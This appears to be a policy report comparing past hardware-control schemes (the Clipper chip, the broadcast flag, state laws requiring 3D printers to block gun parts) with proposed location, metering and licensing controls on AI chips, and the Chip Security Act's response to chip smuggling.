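Blaze also reported a flaw in the chip's design in 1994. Sales were already poor. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a caption to a photograph of the phone's interior, puts the price at over $1,000 per phone, even in bulk. The government was the only major customer, and most of the phones it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. By 1996 the proposal was dead. EFF attributes this to massive public opposition and the flaw, while the caption cites key escrow and the high price. These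 explanations are hard to separate, because few people would have paid $1,000 to encrypt their calls even if the government had held no keys.

### The broadcast flag

American television stations broadcast without encryption, so film studios could not offer receiver makers the bargain they had struck with makers of DVD players. Any receiver could show a programme and pass it to a recorder or computer. The studios worried that viewers would put high-quality copies on the internet.

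The broadcast flag was a small piece of digital code in the television signal. A compliant receiver that detected it would limit copying and refuse to send the programme to non-compliant devices. The flag was easy to detect because broadcasters would insert it for that purpose. But it didn't scramble the programme, so a receiver that ignored it would still work. The scheme therefore depended on every manufacturer complying, including those that didn't want to.

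In late 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, adopted a rule making compliance with the broadcast flag compulsory for equipment sold after 1 July 2005. The idea had come largely from the private sector, according to Mondaq's *Court Refuses to Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag*. Film companies argued that without protection there might be less high-definition programming for broadcast. Some technology companies and consumer groups doubted that the rule was necessary or would work, and worried about its side effects. The rule had an obvious weakness from the start, because people could keep using digital receivers bought before July 2005, and a single unprotected copy is enough to supply the internet.

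Nine library and consumer organisations challenged the rule in court. In May 2005 the D.C. Circuit unanimously overturned it in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005), without deciding whether the flag was a good idea. Congress had given the FCC power over receivers only while they were receiving a broadcast, but the flag controlled what they did with the programme after the transmission was complete.

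The FCC had argued that it could regulate equipment "when the need arises", even in areas it had previously left alone. InternetNews' *Court Lowers Broadcast Flag* quotes the judges' reply that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power. Public Knowledge, one of the groups that brought the case, quotes their observation that in seventy years the FCC had "never before asserted such sweeping authority".

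Schultz (2005), in *Broadcast Flag Regulations Overturned*, concluded that the entertainment industry would have to look elsewhere for help. The industry turned to Congress, which never passed a broadcast flag law, and the FCC deleted the overturned rule in 2011. TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* quotes a warning that the ruling could slow or end some viewers' access to high-quality digital programmes. Stations kept broadcasting in high definition after the ruling. The studios may have believed their prediction, but regulators should be wary when an industry says it will withhold a product unless the law protects it.

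### State laws on 3D printers

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, often of plastic, from a digital design. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a trade association's estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Some now cost only a few hundred dollars. People use them to make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts, and a few use them to make guns.

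Home-made guns without serial numbers are called "ghost guns". Police find them hard to trace, and their makers avoid a background check by a licensed dealer. In 2017 American police forces recovered about 1,600 privately made guns linked to crimes and submitted them to federal authorities. In 2023 the figure was nearly 27,500, including guns assembled from kits. Federal officials did not report how many were 3D-printed.

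About a third of US states already restrict home-made guns, usually by punishing the people who make or possess them. In 2026, legislators in at least three states tried to regulate 3D printers instead.

| State | Measure | Position in December 2026 | When printers would have to block gun parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Part of the state budget | Signed in May 2026 | About 2029, or later if experts find it isn't yet feasible |
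| California | AB 2047 | Signed in September 2026 | Up to three years after the state finds that an industry standard shows it is feasible |
| Washington | HB 2321 | Died in March 2026 | July 2027, if it had passed |

New York acted first. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires state agencies to convene a group of experts, who have a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without blocking technology begins one year after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE*. If the group started work in September 2026, the ban could begin around June 2029. The law also covers machines that carve objects out of solid material, and it exempts buyers who hold both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence.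 If the experts decide that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state need not issue any rules until they decide that it is. It seems that no public report had appeared by early December that the group had met.

California's law began as a much stronger bill. The version before the state senate in June would have required the state to publish standards by September 2028 and manufacturers to declare that their printers met them. From December 2029, shops could have sold only printers on an approved list. The bill would also have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* noted that this ban went further than the proposals in other states.

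The senate removed the fixed dates, the list and the crime. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's Department of Justice to check every quarter, from July 2027 at the latest, whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM has published a standard that shows blocking is feasible, the department has two years to set its own requirements. The sales ban follows a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the requirements and the ban may never take effect. The state assembly approved this version by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

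Washington's blocking bill died in committee, but legislators passed another bill, HB 2320, which the governor signed in March. In *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, Stevenson hoped other states would follow Washington's example. Tom's Hardware also lists a parallel bill in Colorado. EFF reports that free-speech concerns led Colorado to drop a proposal to criminalise access to gun-printing files.

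The 2004 European plan to make banknote detection compulsory concerned software that large manufacturers already used. New York and California passed their laws before 3D printer makers had adopted anything comparable, and the laws' feasibility clauses suggest that legislators weren't sure the technology could be built.

### Arguments over the printer laws

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who sponsored the California bill, argued that the state should prevent the production of printed guns because they have no serial number or paper trail. She said in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package* (2026) that her law "stops these weapons at the source". Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, said in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) that blocking could be "a complete game changer". *Leading the Way*, by the gun-control group Everytown, lists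 police chiefs, doctors and teachers among the bill's supporters.

Supporters don't need to stop everyone. Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that they are betting most people who might print a gun will give up if their printer refuses. Central banks made a similar bet about people who copy money on impulse, but the bet is weaker here because making a working gun takes more time and planning than copying a banknote. One of Everytown's own examples is an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom, and someone that committed would probably not give up after one refusal.

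Groups that seldom agree have opposed the laws. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, in NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), objected that 3D-printing professionals consider the technology impossible to build. EFF, a digital rights group, also opposed both laws. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that the industry group backed the legislation, but that "it's not going to work".

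Hobbyists are especially worried about losing open-source firmware, which owners can change and share, and which has driven much of 3D printing's development. Fabbaloo's *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers* warned that only certified firmware would be legal, which would leave future development to a few large companies. Early drafts of California's bill show how this could happen. One design they allowed put the check in the printer's firmware, and another made the printer accept instructions from only one program, which could be the manufacturer's own. Under either design, the manufacturer would have to lock the printer, much as Sony locks a PlayStation, to stop owners from avoiding the check by installing different software.

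The final California law doesn't prescribe either design, but it defines blocking technology as something "capable of ensuring" that the printer will not start a job until software has checked the file. New York's experts must recommend safeguards against circumvention. Manufacturers might find it hard to meet those requirements without locking the firmware, which would extend the control to the whole machine.

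Privacy is another concern, because the software would have to examine everything a customer prints. A banknote check also examines every page, but it can do so inside the copier without sending information to anyone. Gun detection may be harder to keep inside the machine. New York plans a library of gun designs for developers to use, with safeguards against misuse, and it could hardly put those designs in every printer sold. Manufacturers would need either to convert the library into a form that reveals no usable design or to check customers' files on their own servers, where they would see whatever their customers made.

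Farrar also reports fears that governments or companies would extend the list of forbidden objects to spare parts, models of copyrighted characters or protest symbols, such as the whistles that people printed for demonstrations against ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Farrar found no current plan to extend the list. Still, European police used printer tracking dots to investigate forged railway tickets as well as forged money, so it is reasonable to ask who could add to the list and whether the public would know.

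### Why a gun part is harder to recognise than a banknote

To print an object, the user first gives a digital model to a program called a slicer, which divides the model into layers and works out the movements that will build each one. The printer receives only these movements and follows them, as EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) puts it, "with no overall idea of what it is printing". A check inside the printer would have to reconstruct the object from the movements. A check in the slicer could examine the model directly, but would cover only people who used that slicer.

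Even with the complete shape, the software must decide whether that shape belongs to a gun. A copier only has to find a mark that a central bank put on the note for machines to detect. Hardly any other document carries the mark by accident, and all genuine notes of the same design carry the same one. A counterfeiter also wants the copy to look as much like the original as possible.

Gun parts carry no mark for printers to detect, and designers can make working parts in many different shapes. Innocent objects can also resemble gun parts; Farrar gives pipes and hooks as examples. Some parts have more than one use, so the same shape may be lawful in one project and unlawful in another.

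The likely method is to compare each design with a library of known gun parts and reject those that are similar enough. Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compared this to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells software for searching 3D shapes, said the technology was mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". It may reliably find known parts in ordinary searches, where users want it to succeed. But someone who wants to print a gun has a reason to make the software fail, and could change the design's shape to confuse it. Success in ordinary searches is therefore little evidence of how well it would work here.

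The software's designers would also have to decide how closely an object must resemble a gun before the software refuses to print it. Requiring a closer match would block fewer innocent objects but miss more guns. If each of the world's 3 million printers were used to make one lawful object a week, and the software wrongly refused one in a thousand, it would block 3,000 lawful objects every week. The error rate is invented, but most printers never make a gun, so wrongful refusals could easily outnumber correct ones.

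Ethereum mining was almost as easy to recognise as a marked banknote because it used a single fixed method. AI training is harder to recognise, and so closer to the gun part, because developers can rewrite it freely. A check on an AI chip's identity or location avoids this problem because it relies on a key that the manufacturer put in the chip for that purpose.

### Legal authority, alternatives and trust

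The three efforts had different legal foundations. The Clinton administration needed no new law because it used its existing powers over government purchases and export licences, but it couldn't make anyone buy a Clipper phone. The FCC issued a binding rule without the authority to do so. New York and California passed statutes. Farrar considers statutes a stronger legal basis, although opponents may still argue in court that these laws restrict speech or the right to bear arms.

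The broadcast flag ruling concerned one agency and one statute, so it doesn't settle what the Commerce Department could require of AI chips. American export controls already apply to some goods long after the first sale, including when a foreign buyer resells them in another country. But a rule about who may receive a chip is different from an order to build something into it. Congress could settle the question by passing a law, as the current chip bill would.

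Clipper failed more because buyers had alternatives than because of the law. Anyone who wanted private calls could choose a product without key escrow, and free encryption software was spreading quickly. The broadcast flag would have left fewer choices, because it covered all new receivers in the United States, though old ones would have kept working. Buyers of 3D printers will have several alternatives, since millions of existing printers have no blocking technology, most states don't require it, and hobbyists have long built their own machines from ordinary parts. A mandate on AI chips is more promising than any of these, at least until Chinese chips catch up, because makers of the most advanced chips have much less competition.

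Foreign customers mattered more for Clipper than for the other two proposals. A bank in Frankfurt had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held in two American government offices, so the promise of easier export licences gave manufacturers little incentive. Nvidia now cites Clipper as a warning against controls in its AI chips, and the comparison is apt here because a foreign buyer may worry less about what a control does today than about what the American government could later make it do. The broadcast flag raised little concern of this kind, since it applied to American television. The printer laws could affect foreigners indirectly. EFF argues that manufacturers will sell one design everywhere rather than make a special version for New York, in which case a hobbyist in Berlin could end up with a printer containing New York's control.

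None of these controls offered much to the person paying for the device. Clipper would mainly have helped the police, although AT&T got a large government order. The broadcast flag would have benefited studios by giving viewers a television that did less. If the printer laws work, the public will gain from having fewer untraceable guns. Large printer manufacturers could gain too, because locked firmware would help them sell their own software and add compliance costs for small open-source rivals. That might explain why a trade association would support a law that its chairman expects to fail, though Decker has described the legislation as mostly a political statement.

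## How the proposed controls on AI chips would work

Most proposals for AI chips would check where a chip is, how much it has computed or whether somebody has authorised it to run. New York and California, by contrast, want printers that can recognise a forbidden object. The chip proposals range from the least intrusive, which would only estimate a chip's location, to the most intrusive, which would put a second processor beside the chip to examine everything that goes in and out.

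Of the proposed controls, only location checks have reached customers, as optional software from Nvidia. Some chips already contain meters, and Intel sells licences that unlock parts of a processor, but neither was built to stop an owner determined to get around it. The most ambitious controls exist only as published designs.

### Ping-based location verification

Ping-based location verification times a signal's journey to a chip and back. O'Gara and colleagues describe an exchange between the chip and a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place:

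1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must lie inside all of the resulting circles.

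The maximum distance comes from a short formula:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, because radio signals travel almost that fast. The limit would then be 1,500 km.

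The chip may be much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run in a straight line, networks get congested, and the chip needs a moment to sign its reply. An owner could also delay the reply on purpose. These delays make the chip look farther away, but nothing can make it look nearer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is close, but a slow one could come from a chip nearby or far away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst about a slow reply, so an owner would gain nothing by delaying one.

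This guarantee holds only if the server uses the physical limit. Some methods estimate the distance from typical internet delays instead, which gives a more precise location but can place a chip closer to the server than it really is if its connection is unusually fast.

Assuming that a chip is as far away as the delay allows also causes false alarms. Seoul is about 400 km from the nearest part of China, and light in fibre takes 4 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, so a server in Seoul can rule out China only if the chip's reply arrives within that time. In 2024 a typical round trip between Microsoft's data centres in Seoul and Busan, both in South Korea, took 10 milliseconds. A chip that had never left Busan could therefore be placed only within 1,000 km of Seoul, an area that includes Beijing and Shanghai. A second server in Busan would probably solve the problem. The operator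 can also repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since delays can only add to the time.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough for export controls. IAPS expects a software version to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That would pay for a network of several dozen servers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Chips near the border of a restricted country might need a more accurate method. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links, although owners would have to install antennas.

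CSET, the Georgetown research centre, compared ping-based verification with inspections in person, by post and by video, with inventory software, and with other ways of locating a chip remotely. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on the comparison, said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only physical inspection and ping-based verification currently met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

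Ping-based verification can't locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar points out that this makes it give little information during shipping and storage, when a chip can easily change hands. Avellar suggests using it as a first check and, when something looks wrong, sending an inspector or asking for a video tour. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an owner could stage it or use AI to fake it.

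### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that can estimate a chip's location. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software bases its estimate on how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. It uses confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it and lets the chip attest to its own state. Nvidia designed the software mainly to help data centre operators monitor their chips' performance and condition. Wccftech reported that customers could choose whether to install it, that it would show which country a chip was in, and that Nvidia said it contained no kill switch.

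The software shows that existing chips can support a location check, but not that the check would work on an unwilling owner. A smuggler, for example, would presumably choose not to install the software.

Nvidia may be more confident in private than in public. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could meet the bill's location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," Foster added, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster supports the bill and the association opposes it, but they may not disagree much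 about the engineering. Nvidia can already time a reply, but nobody has yet tested the method on thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

### Metering computation

A meter would count the work a chip does, which a location check cannot show. The chip would sign the total with its private key so that a regulator could check that the figure came from that chip. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a meter could count, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy, and clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. Clock cycles are relatively easy to count and hard to falsify, though they measure running time more than useful work.

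Meters would let regulators check figures that they now take on trust. For example, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators have no independent technical way to verify the totals developers report.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power. Adapting those counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore describes them as the weakest option against a dishonest owner and recommends them only for chips owned by a cooperative cloud company.

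Even an accurate meter on each chip would not show how much computation went into a particular model. If 10,000 chips each record 10²¹ operations, the total is 10²⁵, but the chips may have trained one model at the EU's threshold or 10,000 small ones far below it. To tell the difference, a regulator would need records that link the work of different chips.

### Licences that expire

In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a regulator or manufacturer issues a digital licence for a fixed amount of work and signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature using a public key in memory that the owner can't change. Each licence is tied to one chip and has its own number, so it works only once and only on that chip. The chip's meter counts down the licensed amount, and when it runs out, the chip slows or stops until it receives another licence. *Hardware-Level Governance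 of AI Compute* cites a RAND design in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance.

Expiry matters because a smuggled chip's owner could block an order to stop. With an expiring licence, the regulator only has to refuse the next renewal.

Smaller licences limit how long a stolen chip can run, but operators need more of them. If a licence covers 30 days of normal work, a stolen chip could keep running for up to 30 days, and an operator with 100,000 chips would need about 1.2 million licences a year. Licences for a single day's work would limit the thief to a day but raise the operator's total to 36.5 million. Software could handle the renewals, but any failure in the system could interrupt legitimate work.

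O'Gara and colleagues cite secure boot and Intel On Demand as precedents. Secure boot checks the software on consoles and many other computers when they start. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip. It shows that a licensing system can work commercially, but its customers are mostly businesses that want to stay on good terms with their supplier, so it is weak evidence that licensing would stop smugglers.

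A basic version might not need new hardware. CNAS suggested in 2024 that, as an extra precaution, firmware updates could add an early form of licence to chips already due for export to places with a high risk of diversion.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

A licence check in one place gives an attacker one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of separate checks on each chip. Each check is a small circuit called a security block, which controls a simple but essential job such as adding numbers or directing data. It would work as follows:

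1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use.
3. If the authority approves, it returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's results become useless.

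Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch" because the chip stops unless somebody keeps approving its use. An attacker would have to defeat a large number of blocks on every chip without damaging the working circuits around them, whereas one successful attack is normally enough to compromise a computer system.

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this transistor budget as tight, because smartcards and payment terminals have needed extra circuitry to resist sophisticated attacks. But blocks ten times larger would still take up only about 5% of the chip. Designers may find it easier to spare the transistors than to fit thousands of blocks into a crowded layout without creating faults that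 stop legitimate work.

The design is meant to withstand a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That is up to about $100,000 a chip, nearly four times the $26,000 margin in the smuggling case described earlier. If the blocks met this target, most smugglers would lose money by attacking them. However, nobody has built the blocks, so their resistance to attack is untested.

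Like a modern console, the chip would hold only a public key, so the authority's private key would become the main target. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping secure backups, requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The leak of the HDCP master key undermined copy protection for video cables, and separate keys would prevent one leak from doing the same to every chip.

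Honest owners would depend heavily on the licensing service. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken internet connection would not stop work immediately. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A data centre that lost both its electricity and its connection would have to wait for new licences to arrive by another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device delivered by hand.

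### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most flexible and most intrusive proposal comes from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure with a second computer called a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt, record or block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a system that erases the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

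The guarantee processor could link work done on different chips. Whenever a chip produced a partial result, its processor would attach a signed receipt recording how much computation had gone into it. Processors on other chips would add their chips' computation to the receipt and pass it on. Suppose three groups of chips contributed 3 × 10²³, 4 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ operations to a model. The final receipt could give the total, 1.2 × 10²⁴, or show only that it was below 10²⁵.

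Receipts could also support a claim that something did not happen. A developer could account for everything its chips did in a month, including idle time, to show that they had no capacity left for a secret training run. This works only if the regulator knows about all of the developer's chips.

The system could stop at verification or also enforce rules. For example, it might halt a training run above a certain size that lacked a licence from several governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed new firmware every three months or so. They propose keeping a basic set of harmless uses available after a licence expires, to limit the power this would give the authorities.

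No chip could enforce a rule that depends on the user's intent. Software that searches a computer system for weaknesses performs the same calculations whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, had hoped that chips could enforce agreed rules automatically without reporting anything to anyone. He and his co-authors on the report now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions, partly because a chip can't observe malicious intent and partly because nobody could justify trusting an untried device that much.

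They remain confident that some version can be built, though the first versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. An early system might use a modified network card to supervise a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of the special enclosure. A guarantee processor would have to handle all of the AI chip's traffic, and it is not yet known how much this would slow the chip.

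### Protecting the controls from the owner

All of these proposals build the control into hardware held by the person it restricts. Ping-based verification is especially vulnerable because it relies on a private key inside the chip. If an owner extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, and the server would measure the distance to the wrong device. Nvidia built the H100's security features mainly to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company's software. They were not designed to stop a well-equipped owner from taking the chip apart.

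One response is to identify the chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a method that uses the small differences manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. A program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order of their updates varies slightly from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The server can change the race each time by sending a new number, so an old answer won't work again.

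Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 chips. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, used eight of every ten runs as a reference, and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they made no errors.

This is a promising result from a very small sample. If the single-run error rate held across 100,000 chips, each round of checks would misidentify about 1,200 of them. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives years of use, transport or changes in temperature, or that nobody could imitate it.

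Timing is also a difficulty because each run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey. If the running time varied by 0.1%, or 2.9 milliseconds, the distance limit would change by 290 km. Unless it is very consistent, a fingerprint might confirm which chip replied without showing precisely where the chip was.

Other designs are meant to reveal tampering by a chip's owner, not necessarily to prevent it. CNAS proposes starting with tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent trace for an inspector to find. Tamper-proof chips, which would need fewer inspections, could come later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also treats tamper evidence as the right standard for states, and compares it to the way international inspectors monitor nuclear material. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on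 a few chips, but repeating the work on thousands would be impractical.

Tamper evidence is useful only if an inspector can examine the chip. Inspectors could reasonably expect access to a registered data centre in a cooperative country, or under a treaty that allows visits. Tamper evidence would not help with smuggled chips whose location is unknown, which are the main problem for export controls.

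Besides the iPhone's application lock and the anti-cheating modules in games, CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that protects the owner. It describes the module as highly reliable and protective of customers' privacy. These products show that security modules can work in mass-produced hardware, but few of their users have as much to gain from defeating them as a chip smuggler would.

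### What the controls reveal, and to whom

Whoever runs the servers for a location check learns roughly where a chip is and when it is switched on. The check usually reveals little more than the country, but a server close to the chip could locate it quite precisely. Petrie and colleagues describe two ways to limit what the check reveals. A trusted guarantee processor could delay its replies until they were just fast enough to prove that the chip was in a permitted region. In the Seoul example, a chip that could answer in 1 millisecond might wait until almost 4, which would still rule out China but would not reveal the chip's city. Alternatively, the chip could contact a server anonymously, work out its own maximum distance from that server and report only that it was in an allowed area.

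A meter could expose commercial secrets, since the size of a training run gives competitors a clue to a developer's plans. Receipts could reduce this risk by confirming that a total was below a threshold without revealing the total. This would be a stronger protection than the public had with printer tracking dots, because the regulator would never receive the private details. With the dots, people had to rely on officials' promises to decode pages only in criminal cases.

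Licences reveal less about the work, although frequent renewals would show roughly how much an owner was computing. The greater concern is that whoever issues licences could refuse them. Similarly, if a chip must prove its location to keep running, whoever controls the servers that check it could disable the chip by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest making these requests anonymous, so that the servers can't single out one owner, and designing chips to work with servers run by several states. For licences, they suggest either requiring approval from most of a group of governments, which makes it harder for one country to authorise dangerous work alone, or accepting a licence from any one of them, which makes it harder for one country to shut down another's chips.

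Petrie's security blocks would need to send only about 10 kilobytes of data to request licences. Even that could worry operators who keep a data centre disconnected from the internet for security, because they would have to make sure nothing else left with the requests.

A guarantee processor could see almost everything a chip did, so the chip's owner would have to trust the processor's code. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, and they suggest that experts take apart a sample of finished processors to check that they match the design. But they concede that early versions would need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns the chips and where they are. They also do not expect the first versions to be able to prevent a future update from requiring more information. Foreign buyers would have to consider what a later government might add,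 as they did with the Clipper chip.

Petrie and colleagues argue that a system limited to verification would give states no new coercive power. That is true of the chip itself, but a government could still punish an owner who refused to take part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many countries would object more strongly to remote shutdown, which would give chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over other countries' infrastructure.

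### Which proposals are closest to use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules. It rates a mechanism "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear way to build it. The ratings are based on published literature, not new tests.

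| Mechanism | Most advanced form so far | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location verification | Optional Nvidia software | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Counters built for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Intel's licences for chip functions | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Published design | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Published design | Requires R&D |
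| Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Concept | Speculative |

Governments could already use mechanisms such as cloud companies' billing records, measurements of a data centre's power use, and physical inspections, but most of these rely on a company's cooperation or give only a rough picture. Rival states that signed a treaty would want evidence that didn't depend on trusting each other, such as readings from secure meters or proof of how a model was trained. The review's main finding is that these mechanisms, which treaties would need most, are the least mature. Inspection is a partial exception, since it is available now and useful for treaties, but inspectors can't watch every data centre all the time.

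Avellar thinks exporters could introduce ping-based verification in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates it highly feasible but estimates it would take two to four years. The second estimate may be longer because an international agreement, which both sides would have to trust, demands more.

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop controls that need stronger hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If firms began in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2028 and late 2030, and the controls would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries might be able to make advanced chips, in which case a small group of allies could no longer require the controls on nearly all such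 chips.

Meanwhile, manufacturers keep selling chips without these controls, so O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that can be added to existing hardware, even though these usually offer weaker protection than a new design.

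## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over tracking AI chips

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a reliable way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to China or another restricted country. As of 5 December 2026 it was still a bill, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

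### Estimating how many chips are smuggled

In early 2026, 450,000 chips were enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers. Nobody has counted them. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes add up to a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS then use statistical models to estimate how many more went through schemes that nobody has discovered. In its simplest form the calculation is:

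total smuggled = chips in known schemes ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

Suppose, for illustration, that the known schemes account for 100,000 chips. If 80% of smuggling is discovered, the total is 125,000 chips, but if only 10% is discovered, the total is 1 million. Epoch AI treats both percentages as possible, so the estimate depends more on the assumed discovery rate than on anything in the court records. That rate may also differ between large and small deals, since an order for 2,400 chips attracts more attention than a university buying two.

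Published estimates also differ in what they measure. The 450,000 figure is the number of chips smuggled over two years. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million covers everything up to the end of 2025 and is in H100-equivalents, so a chip more powerful than the H100 counts as more than one.

The case for acting against smuggling doesn't depend on a precise figure, because even Epoch AI's lowest estimate is almost three times the 100,000 chips that a leading developer might use to train a model. But it will be hard to tell whether a new law has worked. If investigators uncover fewer schemes, smugglers may have given up or become more careful. Location checks could help by giving officials a list of chips that nobody can account for.

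The smuggling of AI chips is no longer in dispute. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them, according to a preview of his testimony in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*.

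### Trackers hidden in shipments

American officials have already tracked some chips without the buyers' knowledge. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had placed location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China, hiding some in the packaging and others inside the servers.

Investigators add these trackers to individual shipments without the chip maker's involvement, so they aren't built-in controls. They suit an investigation of one suspected network, but they depend on secrecy, and smugglers seem to have known about them for some time. People who resold restricted chips in China told Reuters that they regularly checked servers for trackers, and court papers in an American case describe one alleged smuggler telling another to look for them. Once a smuggler removes the tracker, the chip still works normally, but officials can no longer track it.

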